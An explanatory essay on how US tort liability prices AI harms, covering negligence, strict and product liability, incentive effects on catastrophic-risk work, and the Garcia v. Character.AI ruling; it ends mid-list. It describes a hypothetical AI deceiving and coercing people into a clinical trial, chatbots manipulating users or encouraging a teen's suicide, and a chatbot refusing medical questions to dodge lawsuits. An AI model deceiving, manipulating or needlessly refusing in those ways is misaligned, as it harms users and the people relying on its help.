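# Which AI harms tort liability makes developers pay for, and which it leaves out

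## How does tort law make a company pay for harm?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Examples include careless injury, defamation and deceit. The injured person, called the plaintiff, starts the case and wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial. Most US tort law is state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as the purposes of tort law.

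Deterrence is the purpose of tort law that matters most for AI safety. A developer that expects to pay for the injuries its systems cause has a financial reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on expected liability, which is the probability that the developer will have to pay multiplied by the amount it would pay. A harm is priced when expected liability roughly matches the expected cost to other people, and unpriced when expected liability falls far short of that cost.

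Two cases show how far apart harms can lie on this scale. Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The family has suffered one very grave loss, has the transcripts, and knows which company made the product. Several families have sued over such deaths, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts their cases among the first major batch of tort suits about general-purpose AI models. Now suppose an AI assistant gives slightly bad advice to a million people and costs each of them $20. The total loss is $20 million, but nobody has lost enough to hire a lawyer, and most never notice. A million users is a realistic number, since *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

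### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence, the most common basis for a tort claim, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts apply an objective standard. In the leading English case, a farmer's hayrick caught fire and the flames spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that the farmer had acted to the best of his ability but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better. The objective standard helps plaintiffs who sue over AI systems whose inner workings nobody can see. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that a court can judge whether the company behaved reasonably without reconstructing how the model reached its output.

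How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known answer in a dispute over a barge. In January 1944 the crew of a tug readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor, and the row broke adrift. A tanker's propeller holed one of the barges, the *Anna C*, which sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

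B < P × L.

Keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk in a crowded wartime harbour. The barge's owner therefore recovered only two thirds of its loss from the sinking, though it recovered all of its loss from the collision.

With a small change, the formula also determines how much precaution a company should take. For example, a chatbot company might face a yearly risk of an accident that does $50 million of harm. It could add a safety filter, or both a filter and human reviewers.

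| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Filter | $2 million | 4% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Filter and reviewers | $4 million | 2% | $1 million | $5 million |

The filter costs $2 million and removes $3 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. The reviewers cost another $2 million but remove only $1 million more, so a company without them has still taken reasonable care. Courts seldom have figures this precise. A new kind of AI system may have no accident record from which to estimate the probability of harm, so judges rely on other evidence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while complying with regulations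 is normally necessary but not sufficient to avoid being found negligent.

### Strict liability and the amount of activity

Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The company in the example would still buy the filter and nothing more, because it now bears the full amount in the last column, which is lowest there at $4 million. Shavell (2005) generalises this in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society does best at the x that minimises x + p(x)h, and a strictly liable company minimises the same sum. A company liable only for negligence also chooses that x, provided courts set the standard of care there, because it would have to pay for accidents if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

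Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of an activity they lead companies to undertake. With the filter in place, $2 million of expected harm remains each year. Under negligence the victims bear it, since the company took reasonable care. Suppose the chatbot service earns $3 million a year before safety costs, and that this is also its value to society. Under negligence the company pays $2 million for the filter, clears $1 million and keeps the service running, although the filter and the remaining harm together cost society $4 million. Under strict liability the company would also pay for the remaining harm and lose $1 million a year, so it would close or shrink the service. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first drew this distinction between levels of care and levels of activity.

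This gap arises because courts judge negligence by how carefully someone acted, and hardly ever by whether they should have done less of the activity. The same gap exists for any precaution that a court cannot observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how hard its engineers looked for failures before a release. A strictly liable company has reason to take such precautions even though no court could check them.

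A serious argument against strict liability is that it can close services worth keeping. If the chatbot service were worth $6 million to society but the company could capture only $3 million of that, strict liability would close it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that AI development may bring outsiders large benefits of this sort. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers partly because it takes more account of these benefits.

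American courts reserve strict liability mostly for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. They look for uncommon activities that remain seriously dangerous even when done with reasonable care. Shavell (2018) considers it a logical error to require that the activity be uncommon, because some common activities are also dangerous enough to deserve strict liability. Only a few firms develop the most advanced AI systems, so a court could conceivably add that work to the list. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that many courts would, because judges rarely extend the list and typically refuse to apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object is no longer in the manufacturer's possession.

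### Product liability

Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. Its main American texts are the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and lawyers, summarizes the law. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook, reprints them. The 1965 text made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken all possible care. The 1998 text sorts defects into three kinds.

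A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, the driver of a nearly new pickup truck blamed a crash on a rear axle that had come loose. Ford replied that the crash had torn the axle loose. A jury awarded the driver $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Such claims are hard to apply to AI models because every copy of a model is normally the same.

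A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's plan, so it affects every unit. A product has a *warning defect* when the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A chatbot that keeps up a role-play with a suicidal user might have a design defect. If its maker also told parents nothing about that risk, the parents might also claim a warning defect.

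Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the product's risks against the costs and benefits of making it safer. The 1998 Restatement also requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design. For the chatbot, that might be a version that stops the role-play and refers the user to a crisis line. The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula, but it applies to the product rather than the company's conduct. The Restatement keeps true strict liability only for manufacturing defects, and a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell describes its design test as "negligence-inflected". Most states now expect plaintiffs to show an alternative design in ordinary design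 cases, though a few still rely on consumer expectations alone.

Critics of the consumer expectations test fear that it would make an AI developer pay for every error, since no user expects to be harmed. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) replies that consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect perfection, so an injury alone need not count as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule for negligence, under which a plaintiff could take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much as a person committing a crime or an intentional tort would.

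All of this assumes that an AI model is a product. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complains in its model bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), that courts remain unsure whether it is.

### The conditions for payment

Whichever form of liability applies, a harm leads to payment only if it meets a series of conditions.

- Courts must recognise the kind of damage. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify, and emotional or reputational harm does within limits. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, usually does not. If someone carelessly wrecks the only bridge to an island, the bridge's owner can recover, but the island's shops cannot recover for the customers they lose. Interference with an election, or a general decline in the quality of public information, fits the recognised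 categories even less well.
- The company must have owed the victim a duty. Everyone owes reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. Courts disagree about how far this extends to harm that a criminal does with a company's product, as the divided case law on gun manufacturers shows.
- There must be a breach of that duty, or a defect in the product. Only true strict liability dispenses with both.
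- The plaintiff must prove causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach or defect, and it was not too remote a consequence. Courts generally require a probability above 50%. Shavell points out that a company which knows its share of the probability will always stay below that line never pays, and so has no reason under this rule to reduce the risk.
- The victim must be able to identify a defendant. Someone whose bank password a thief steals with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI played a part, still less whose. Several firms may also have had a hand in the system, from the original developer to the company that adapted it.
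- The claim must be worth bringing. Shavell gives the example of an accident that is certain to happen and does harm of 100, which a precaution costing 1 would make 99% less likely. If suing costs the victim 200, no victim sues, and the injurer does not bother with the precaution. Society loses 100, when a credible threat of suit would have cut its expected costs to 4.
- The victim must sue in time. Legislatures set deadlines for tort claims, often of a few years, and some illnesses and losses take longer than that to appear.
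- The defendant must be able to pay. A company facing damages beyond its assets and insurance is judgment-proof for the excess, which therefore gives it no further reason for care.

If a harm has an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, given that it has met the ones before, the chance that it meets them all is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Without the filter, the chatbot company would then expect to pay roughly $840,000 a year for $5 million of expected harm, so a $2 million filter would no longer save it money, even though each condition is likely to be met. Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach, but that raises the expected bill only to about $1 million. For the million people who lost $20 each, several of the probabilities are close to zero.

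Punitive damages could close part of this gap. Ordinary damages compensate the victim. A defendant who negligently does $3,000 of damage to property owes the owner $3,000, and may also owe a sum for pain and suffering if someone is injured. Punitive damages go beyond compensation in order to punish or deter. Shavell shows that if injurers who ought to pay do so only with probability q, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. A company that pays in one case out of four should therefore pay four times the harm. But courts award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, whether or not the injurer was likely to escape liability, and constitutional and statutory limits may cap the awards. Punitive damages are also very rare outside the United States. Multiplying damages has no effect when a harm never leads to payment, because there is no award to multiply.

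A company may take care even when it expects little liability. Shavell finds that when customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, so firms take proper care even without liability. This fails when customers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, as is probably usual for people choosing a chatbot, and it does not protect strangers who never bought the product. Liability can also lead to excessive care, because companies that are unsure where a court will set the standard of care, or how accurately it will measure what they did, may take more precautions than are worthwhile to avoid being found liable.

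### Setting prices or redressing wrongs

The arithmetic so far treats damages as a price, which some legal philosophers think misunderstands tort law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* sets out the dispute. Economic theorists such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner see tort law as a means of reaching the right level of safety. In Posner's version, victims receive damages only to induce them to sue.

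Ernest Weinrib objects that the economic account explains separately why the defendant pays and why the plaintiff collects, but not why this defendant owes this plaintiff. If incentives were all that mattered, the defendant could pay a fine to the state and the victim could draw on a public fund. Weinrib's alternative is corrective justice, an idea taken from Aristotle. On this view, a wrong is a single transaction between two parties, and the remedy puts it right between them. Jules Coleman likewise argues that economic analysis leaves out the central fact of any tort case, which is that the defendant wronged this particular plaintiff.

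John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky accept that picture of the wrong but explain the remedy differently, with a theory they call civil recourse. They argue that because the state forbids people to take matters into their own hands, it owes them a lawful way to confront those who wronged them, even when no sum could repair the loss, as with the death of a child. Several legal rules fit these theories well. A buyer who pays for a forged painting because of a lie the seller told somebody else cannot sue the seller for fraud. There is also no general duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy, which is hard to explain if the aim is to get people to prevent losses whenever prevention costs less than the loss.

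Economists reply that courts hear disputes between two parties for practical reasons, including historical accident and the usefulness of leaving lawsuits to people with money at stake. They add that American antitrust law also uses private suits to police harms to the whole market. Posner and Calabresi, who both became federal judges, call the principle of civil recourse true but empty because it does not help a judge decide who wins or how much to award. Defenders of corrective justice answer that they never denied that a lawsuit between two parties could serve some further goal. They claim that the court's reasoning concerns only what happened between plaintiff and defendant. That seems right as a description of how judges reason, but it does not explain how having to pay affects a company's behaviour.

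The two sides need not disagree on that question, since the corrective justice account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, does not deny that liability deters carelessness. A company that has paid a bereaved family several million dollars has the same financial reason to avoid another such payment whether the judge meant to set a price or to right a wrong, and researchers can study how it responds without deciding which theory is right. The theories do differ over the harms that liability leaves out. An economist would see the losses of the million people who lost $20 each as a failure of deterrence that better rules might fix. Weinrib, or Goldberg and Zipursky, could answer that careless advice that loses someone a little money may not violate any right that tort law protects, and that preventing such losses is a job for regulators.

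## Can liability for some harms reduce the effort spent on others?

A company that often has to pay for injuries, but seldom for its other harms, has good reason to work on preventing injuries. This does not necessarily mean it will do less about the other harms. Liability for one harm can have three different effects on a harm the company seldom pays for, each under its own condition.

- *Neglect* is too little work on an unpriced harm because preventing it saves the company little. It needs nothing more than low expected liability for that harm, and it would exist even if nobody could sue over injuries.
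- *Diversion* is a fall in work on an unpriced harm because liability for another harm draws effort away from it. It happens when both kinds of work depend on something the company cannot readily get more of, such as expert staff, computing power or time before a release.
- *Spillover* is a reduction in an unpriced harm produced by precautions taken against a priced one. It happens when the same precaution works against both.

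Liability for one harm reduces the effort put into preventing another only if it diverts resources, such as engineers' time, away from that other harm. Developers may also neglect a harm simply because they aren't liable for it. Lawmakers who mistook this neglect for diversion might cut developers' liability for injuries in the hope of freeing engineers for other safety work. Developers would then do less to prevent injuries and no more to prevent other harms, and any protection their injury precautions had given against those other harms would be lost.

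### Neglect: a company with three hazards

Suppose an AI developer's products create three hazards, each of which costs other people an expected $100 million a year. The developer pays for injuries to individuals half the time, so its expected liability for them is $50 million. It pays for losses spread thinly over many users 1% of the time, so its expected liability for those is $1 million. The third hazard is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The developer has only $50 billion of assets, so it could pay at most a twentieth of that damage, and its expected liability is $5 million.

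For $10 million a year, the developer can buy a measure that cuts any one of these hazards by 30%.

| Hazard | Expected harm | Expected liability | Measure saves society | Measure saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual injuries | $100 million | $50 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Thinly spread losses | $100 million | $1 million | $30 million | $0.3 million |
| Catastrophe | $100 million | $5 million | $30 million | $1.5 million |

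All three measures are worth buying from society's point of view, but a developer interested only in profit buys just the one against injuries. The other two would have cost $20 million and prevented $60 million of expected harm. Injury liability is not why the developer skips them, since it would buy none of the three if nobody could sue over injuries.

A developer that expects low liability for a harm may still take cheap precautions against it. In an example from Jules Coleman's *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), a company that would pay damages of 5 for a harm of 10 still takes a precaution that costs 3, but not one that costs 6. The developer in the earlier example would likewise buy the catastrophe measure if it cost less than $1.5 million. Developers are therefore most likely to neglect expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for months.

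Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give facial recognition as an example. A company might prefer to sell a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but safeguards may not be worth the money to a company that is neither liable for the misuse nor subject to regulation. Liability is even less likely to cover some other contributions to risk. In a post for LawAI, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its model and training process. Its rivals catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the developer that published the details liable for the resulting harm.

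AI companies do some work on harms that liability doesn't make them pay for. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run, fund and staff these companies care about more than profit, and that their other motives mostly favour safety. Without this voluntary work, there would be no effort for liability to divert to the harms it covers.

### Diversion: when tasks compete

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when rewarding one task reduces work on another. They began with a dispute over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing.

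In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but cannot observe effort directly, only an imperfect measure of the results. The worker chooses effort t₁ on one task and t₂ on the other, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a reward of α₁ for each measured unit of the first task and α₂ for each unit of the second. The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

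α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task. To apply this to a developer, let t₁ be work on injuries and t₂ work on catastrophe. Then α₁ is the liability that a unit of injury work saves, and α₂ is everything that motivates a unit of catastrophe work, including conscience and reputation.

Now suppose that a court ruling raises α₁ and leaves α₂ alone. Because α₂ has not changed, the cost of a little more catastrophe work must end up where it started. Any effect of the extra injury work on that cost has to be offset by a change in the amount of catastrophe work. For small changes this gives

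change in t₂ ÷ change in t₁ = −C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂.

C₂₂ is the rate at which catastrophe work gets more expensive as the company does more of it. C₁₂ is the effect of injury work on the cost of catastrophe work. Because C₂₂ is positive, the sign of C₁₂ determines whether more injury work reduces or increases catastrophe work. For example, if the cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂, then C₁₂ is k. In this example, α₂ stays at 6 while α₁ rises from 6 to 9.

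| Relation between the tasks | Injury work | Catastrophe work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (k = 0) | rises from 6 to 9 | stays at 6 |
| Competing (k = 0.5) | rises from 4 to 8 | falls from 4 to 2 |
| Mutually helpful (k = −0.5) | rises from 12 to 16 | rises from 12 to 14 |

If preventing injuries and preventing catastrophes are independent tasks, developers may put far too little effort into preventing catastrophes, but the ruling does not reduce that effort further. If the tasks compete, the ruling shifts effort from catastrophes to injuries. If work on injuries makes work on catastrophes cheaper, for example because both need the same monitoring software, the ruling increases both.

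Holmstrom and Milgrom consider tasks that compete completely, meaning that the worker finds an hour spent on one as burdensome as an hour spent on the other. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the owner without some of those unmeasured qualities. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's effort into finishing on time. Under a fixed fee, the builder still willingly does a reasonable amount of work and is content to divide it as the owner wishes.

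The analogy to AI is weak, though this conclusion would favour abolishing liability for injuries so that engineers could work on preventing catastrophes out of conviction. An employer in the model sets rewards to get the best overall result, whereas courts award damages one case at a time and also have to compensate injured people. The conclusion also assumes that the amount of willing effort is fixed, but a company can usually hire more people.

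Whether liability for injuries reduces the effort spent on catastrophe depends heavily on whether the developer can hire more engineers. Suppose nobody can yet sue over injuries, and the founders of the developer with three hazards care enough about catastrophe to buy the $10 million measure against it, although it saves the company only $1.5 million. They give up $8.5 million a year. Then the courts begin to allow injury claims, and the injury measure becomes worth a net $5 million to the company. If the company can find a second team of engineers, it buys both measures. If only one team is available, keeping it on catastrophe means giving up the $5 million as well, for a total of $13.5 million. Founders who would give up $8.5 million but not $13.5 million move the team to injuries. Expected harm from injuries falls by $30 million, expected harm from catastrophe rises by $30 million, and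 total expected harm stays the same.

How often AI developers are in this position is an empirical question. Askell and colleagues say hardware, data and research talent may become scarce, and they expect careful development to take longer than careless development. Extra time may be harder to get than any of those resources. If a company will delay a release by a month at most, tests for injuries and tests for catastrophe must share that month unless they can run at the same time.

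Some evidence suggests that firms take the problem seriously when they pay their own staff. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a manager with a large bonus would let the long-term value of somebody else's restaurant decline. The pattern fits their model, but it concerns individual employees, whose time is more limited than a large company's.

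Their analysis also suggests guarding against diversion by giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another. A developer could have one team for the kinds of injury that lead to lawsuits and another, with its own budget and computing power, for catastrophic risk. This works only if managers do not take money from the second team's budget when lawsuits arrive.

### Spillover: when one precaution serves two harms

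Suppose the developer has not yet bought anything and can spend $16 million on a joint measure that cuts both injuries and the risk of catastrophe by 30%. The company buys it because it saves $16.5 million in liability, $15 million for injuries and $1.5 million for catastrophe. Society saves $60 million, half of it from the lower risk of a catastrophe for which the company would hardly ever pay. Injury liability provides nearly all of the incentive, since the savings in catastrophe liability alone would cover less than a tenth of the measure's cost.

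This result assumes that the company has no cheaper way to deal with injuries. If it can also choose the $10 million injury measure, it gains $5 million from that measure and only $0.5 million from the joint one. It therefore chooses the injury measure, although the joint measure is worth $44 million to society after its cost and the injury measure only $20 million. Adding the joint measure afterwards would not be profitable, because the company would have less injury liability left to reduce. The joint measure would be the more profitable choice only if expected liability for catastrophe exceeded $20 million instead of $5 million.

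Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge AI companies for catastrophic risk through punitive damages. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he raises the concern that, under this proposal, companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases without actually solving the catastrophic risk". In one of his examples, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The company could respond by barring its systems from recruiting patients. That would prevent a repeat of the lawsuit, but it would not remove the system's tendency to deceive people in other tasks. Finding out why the system deceived people, and training it not to, might also reduce much larger dangers.

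In a comment under the post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil uses the term "elasticity" for what can be read as the percentage fall in catastrophic risk that accompanies a 1% fall in the harm people can sue over. The elasticity is 1 for the joint measure and 0 for the narrow one. If the joint measure's elasticity were one half, it would save the company only $15.75 million, and the company would not buy it even if no other measure were available.

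Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI, and it probably varies a lot between precautions. A filter for conversations about suicide may do little to prevent cyberattacks, while better methods for making models follow instructions could help with both. Weil expects many dangerous failures to be related to near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could plausibly have done far more. But Weil concedes in AXRP that some failures may have no related near misses, and injury lawsuits would then give companies little reason to look for those failures. Narrow fixes can also remove the minor incidents that would have warned people of a larger problem.

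### When courts weigh harms that lead to no damages

The developer with three hazards ignores harms that it will not have to pay for. A court could try to correct this by counting those harms when it decides whether the developer was careless. In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) explains why that may not be enough. Negligence law generally follows what Porat calls the alignment principle, under which courts set the standard of care using the same risks for which they award damages. A misalignment arises when the two sets of risks differ.

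Suppose a precaution costs 7 and would prevent expected harm of 10, half of it physical and half emotional, and victims cannot recover for the emotional half. If the court also ignores emotional harm when setting the standard of care, the precaution costs more than the 5 of harm that counts, so skipping it is not negligent. If the court includes emotional harm in the standard, skipping the precaution is negligent, but the company pays expected damages of only 5, less than the precaution costs. Either way, a company that looks only at cost does not take the precaution. Porat is unsure which approach courts follow.

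The same gap can leave people unprotected even when they have a right to damages. In another of Porat's examples, a factory could put railings on a staircase for 80. Railings would reduce expected harm by 60 for disabled workers and 30 for other workers, a total of 90, so they are worth installing. But a court may decide that the employer was careless only toward disabled workers, and award damages to them alone. The employer would then rather pay 60 in damages than spend 80 on railings. Disabled workers keep falling, and the compensation they receive rarely makes up for a bodily injury.

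A measure that protects against both injuries and catastrophe can fail in the same way. If it cost $20 million, it would still save society $60 million but would save the developer only $16.5 million, so the developer would not adopt it. Unless a cheaper measure against injuries were available, the developer would do nothing about injuries either. Charging developers too little for catastrophe can therefore reduce protection against injuries, which is the reverse of the usual concern.

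Damages that are too high affect spending on precautions less than damages that are too low. In Porat's illustration, expected harm is 10 and courts require precautions of up to 10. A company facing damages of 5 spends no more than 5, while one facing damages of 15 spends only 10 unless it is unsure what a court will require. Standards of care for AI are unsettled, so developers could well spend too much on preventing the injuries most likely to bring lawsuits. If their staff or time is limited, some of that extra effort is taken from work on other harms.

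Companies can also replace one harm with another without moving any staff. Porat imagines an obstetrician choosing between a vaginal birth and a caesarean when the vaginal birth is safer for the patient. If the vaginal birth goes wrong, a lawsuit is likely. The harms of a caesarean are often too small to sue over, and the serious ones, such as a lower chance of having another child, may appear years later and be hard to trace to the doctor's decision. A doctor worried about lawsuits may therefore choose the caesarean. Similarly, a chatbot company might stop its product from answering medical questions. Nobody could then sue over bad advice, and a user who missed a warning sign because the chatbot refused to answer would find it very hard to prove a loss.

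Two legal theorists dispute Porat's account. Coleman argues that tort law has its own notion of alignment, which requires only that the wrong the plaintiff has proved justifies the remedy. On this view, a gap between the risk and the damages may matter to an economist but is not a defect in tort law. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, replies that the gap is deliberate in negligence law. Damages for a death usually leave out the lost pleasures of life, but the duty of care covers the full danger because companies may not pay damages as a substitute for taking care. Companies that try this can face punitive damages and sometimes criminal liability.

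Porat replies to Geistfeld that courts do not routinely impose either sanction in the misalignments he describes. This is the more important point for developers' incentives, because a duty that is cheap to break has little effect on a company that cares only about cost. Geistfeld also observes that courts exclude most emotional and economic losses without physical injury from the duty of care. A developer that ignores these excluded losses pays no damages and breaks no duty.

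### What each effect would look like from outside

If neglect is the main effect, developers' spending to prevent each kind of harm should follow expected liability more closely than expected harm. A new wave of injury lawsuits should increase work on preventing injuries and leave other safety work unchanged. Work on a harm that liability leaves out should grow when something else makes that harm more costly to the company, such as a fine or a new insurance requirement.

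If liability for injuries diverts effort, work on the harms that liability leaves out should fall soon after liability for injuries rises. A fall in that work's share of the safety budget is not enough to show diversion. Suppose a developer has 20 people working on injuries and 20 on catastrophe, and after a lawsuit it hires 40 more for injuries. The catastrophe team's share of the safety staff falls from half to a quarter, even though the team has lost nobody. In a fast-growing company, diversion could also mean that the team grows less than it otherwise would have, which researchers could detect only by comparing the company with similar ones that faced no new liability. The effect should be strongest where specialists or computing power are scarcest, and should fade as the company hires.

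To detect spillover, researchers would have to measure the harm itself or test for the behaviour that leads to it. Counting staff would miss it, because a harm can fall without anybody working on it. For example, after a lawsuit over a chatbot that manipulated a vulnerable user, researchers could test whether the company's next model also manipulates people less in negotiations or sales, which were not part of the lawsuit. If the model improved only in conversations like the one in the lawsuit, the company probably made a narrow fix.

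## What harms from chatbots and other software have courts allowed claims for?

For decades, people who suffered losses through faulty software rarely won damages from the company that wrote it, partly because of contracts. In a software licence, the maker usually promises little about how well the software works and caps what it will pay, often at the price of the software. These terms do not bind a stranger who never accepted them, and courts are reluctant to enforce them when someone is physically hurt. But most software failures cause only financial loss, and courts usually treat pure economic loss as a matter for contract law rather than tort law.

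In negligence cases, American courts mostly refused to recognise a tort of computer malpractice. A court can judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons do, but programmers need no licence and share no settled rules of practice.

Product liability, which does not depend on professional standards, applies only to products. The 1965 Restatement gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory was that software is not a product. Courts were especially firm when the harm came from ideas that a program conveyed. In one case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. In another, plaintiffs blamed games, films and websites for a killer's crimes. Both product liability claims failed because judges held that ideas and images are not products, even if the disc or cassette that carries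 them is.

American law adds two more defences. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat suits over what their users post. It fits chatbots less well, because the company's own model writes the text. AI companies may still invoke it, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. Plaintiffs suing online services try to avoid it by basing their claims on specific design features.

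The other defence is the First Amendment, which limits both censorship and damages for speech. One commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argues that people should be able to create works without fearing that a jury will hold them liable if a tiny fraction of the audience behaves harmfully. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replies in the same article that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

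### Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Character.AI

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered several of these defences in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He quit his basketball team, his schoolwork suffered, and a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told one of the characters that he could come home to it right away. The character encouraged him, and he then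 took his own life.

Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, and they asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, to which product liability does not apply. Garcia had complained about both the app's design and what its characters said, and Conway treated the two separately. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as stuttering and a display that imitated typing. Conway held that the app is a product for claims about defects like these, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have been what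 finally harmed Sewell, but in Conway's view they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Conway relied on an earlier Florida case about Lyft, the taxi service. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed. This distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a distracting screen, since almost everything a chatbot does consists of words.

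Garcia's negligence claim required her to show that the companies owed a duty of care, rather than that the chatbot was a product. Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Conway accepted a broader basis for the duty, under which anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce that risk if they can control it. Garcia had described many warnings about the dangers of such chatbots, and the companies controlled the release.

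Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway asked why the comparison held, since the Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, calls this part of the ruling plainly wrong. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real uncertainty is who the speaker is.

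Conway allowed two claims against Google, a ruling that matters to any developer that supplies models to other companies. In 2021 Google refused to release an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers who had wanted to release it left to found Character Technologies. Google later provided the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

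- *Google as the maker of a component.* The supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and the computing power the app could not run without. If Character Technologies had merely used methods that Google had made public, that would not have been enough.
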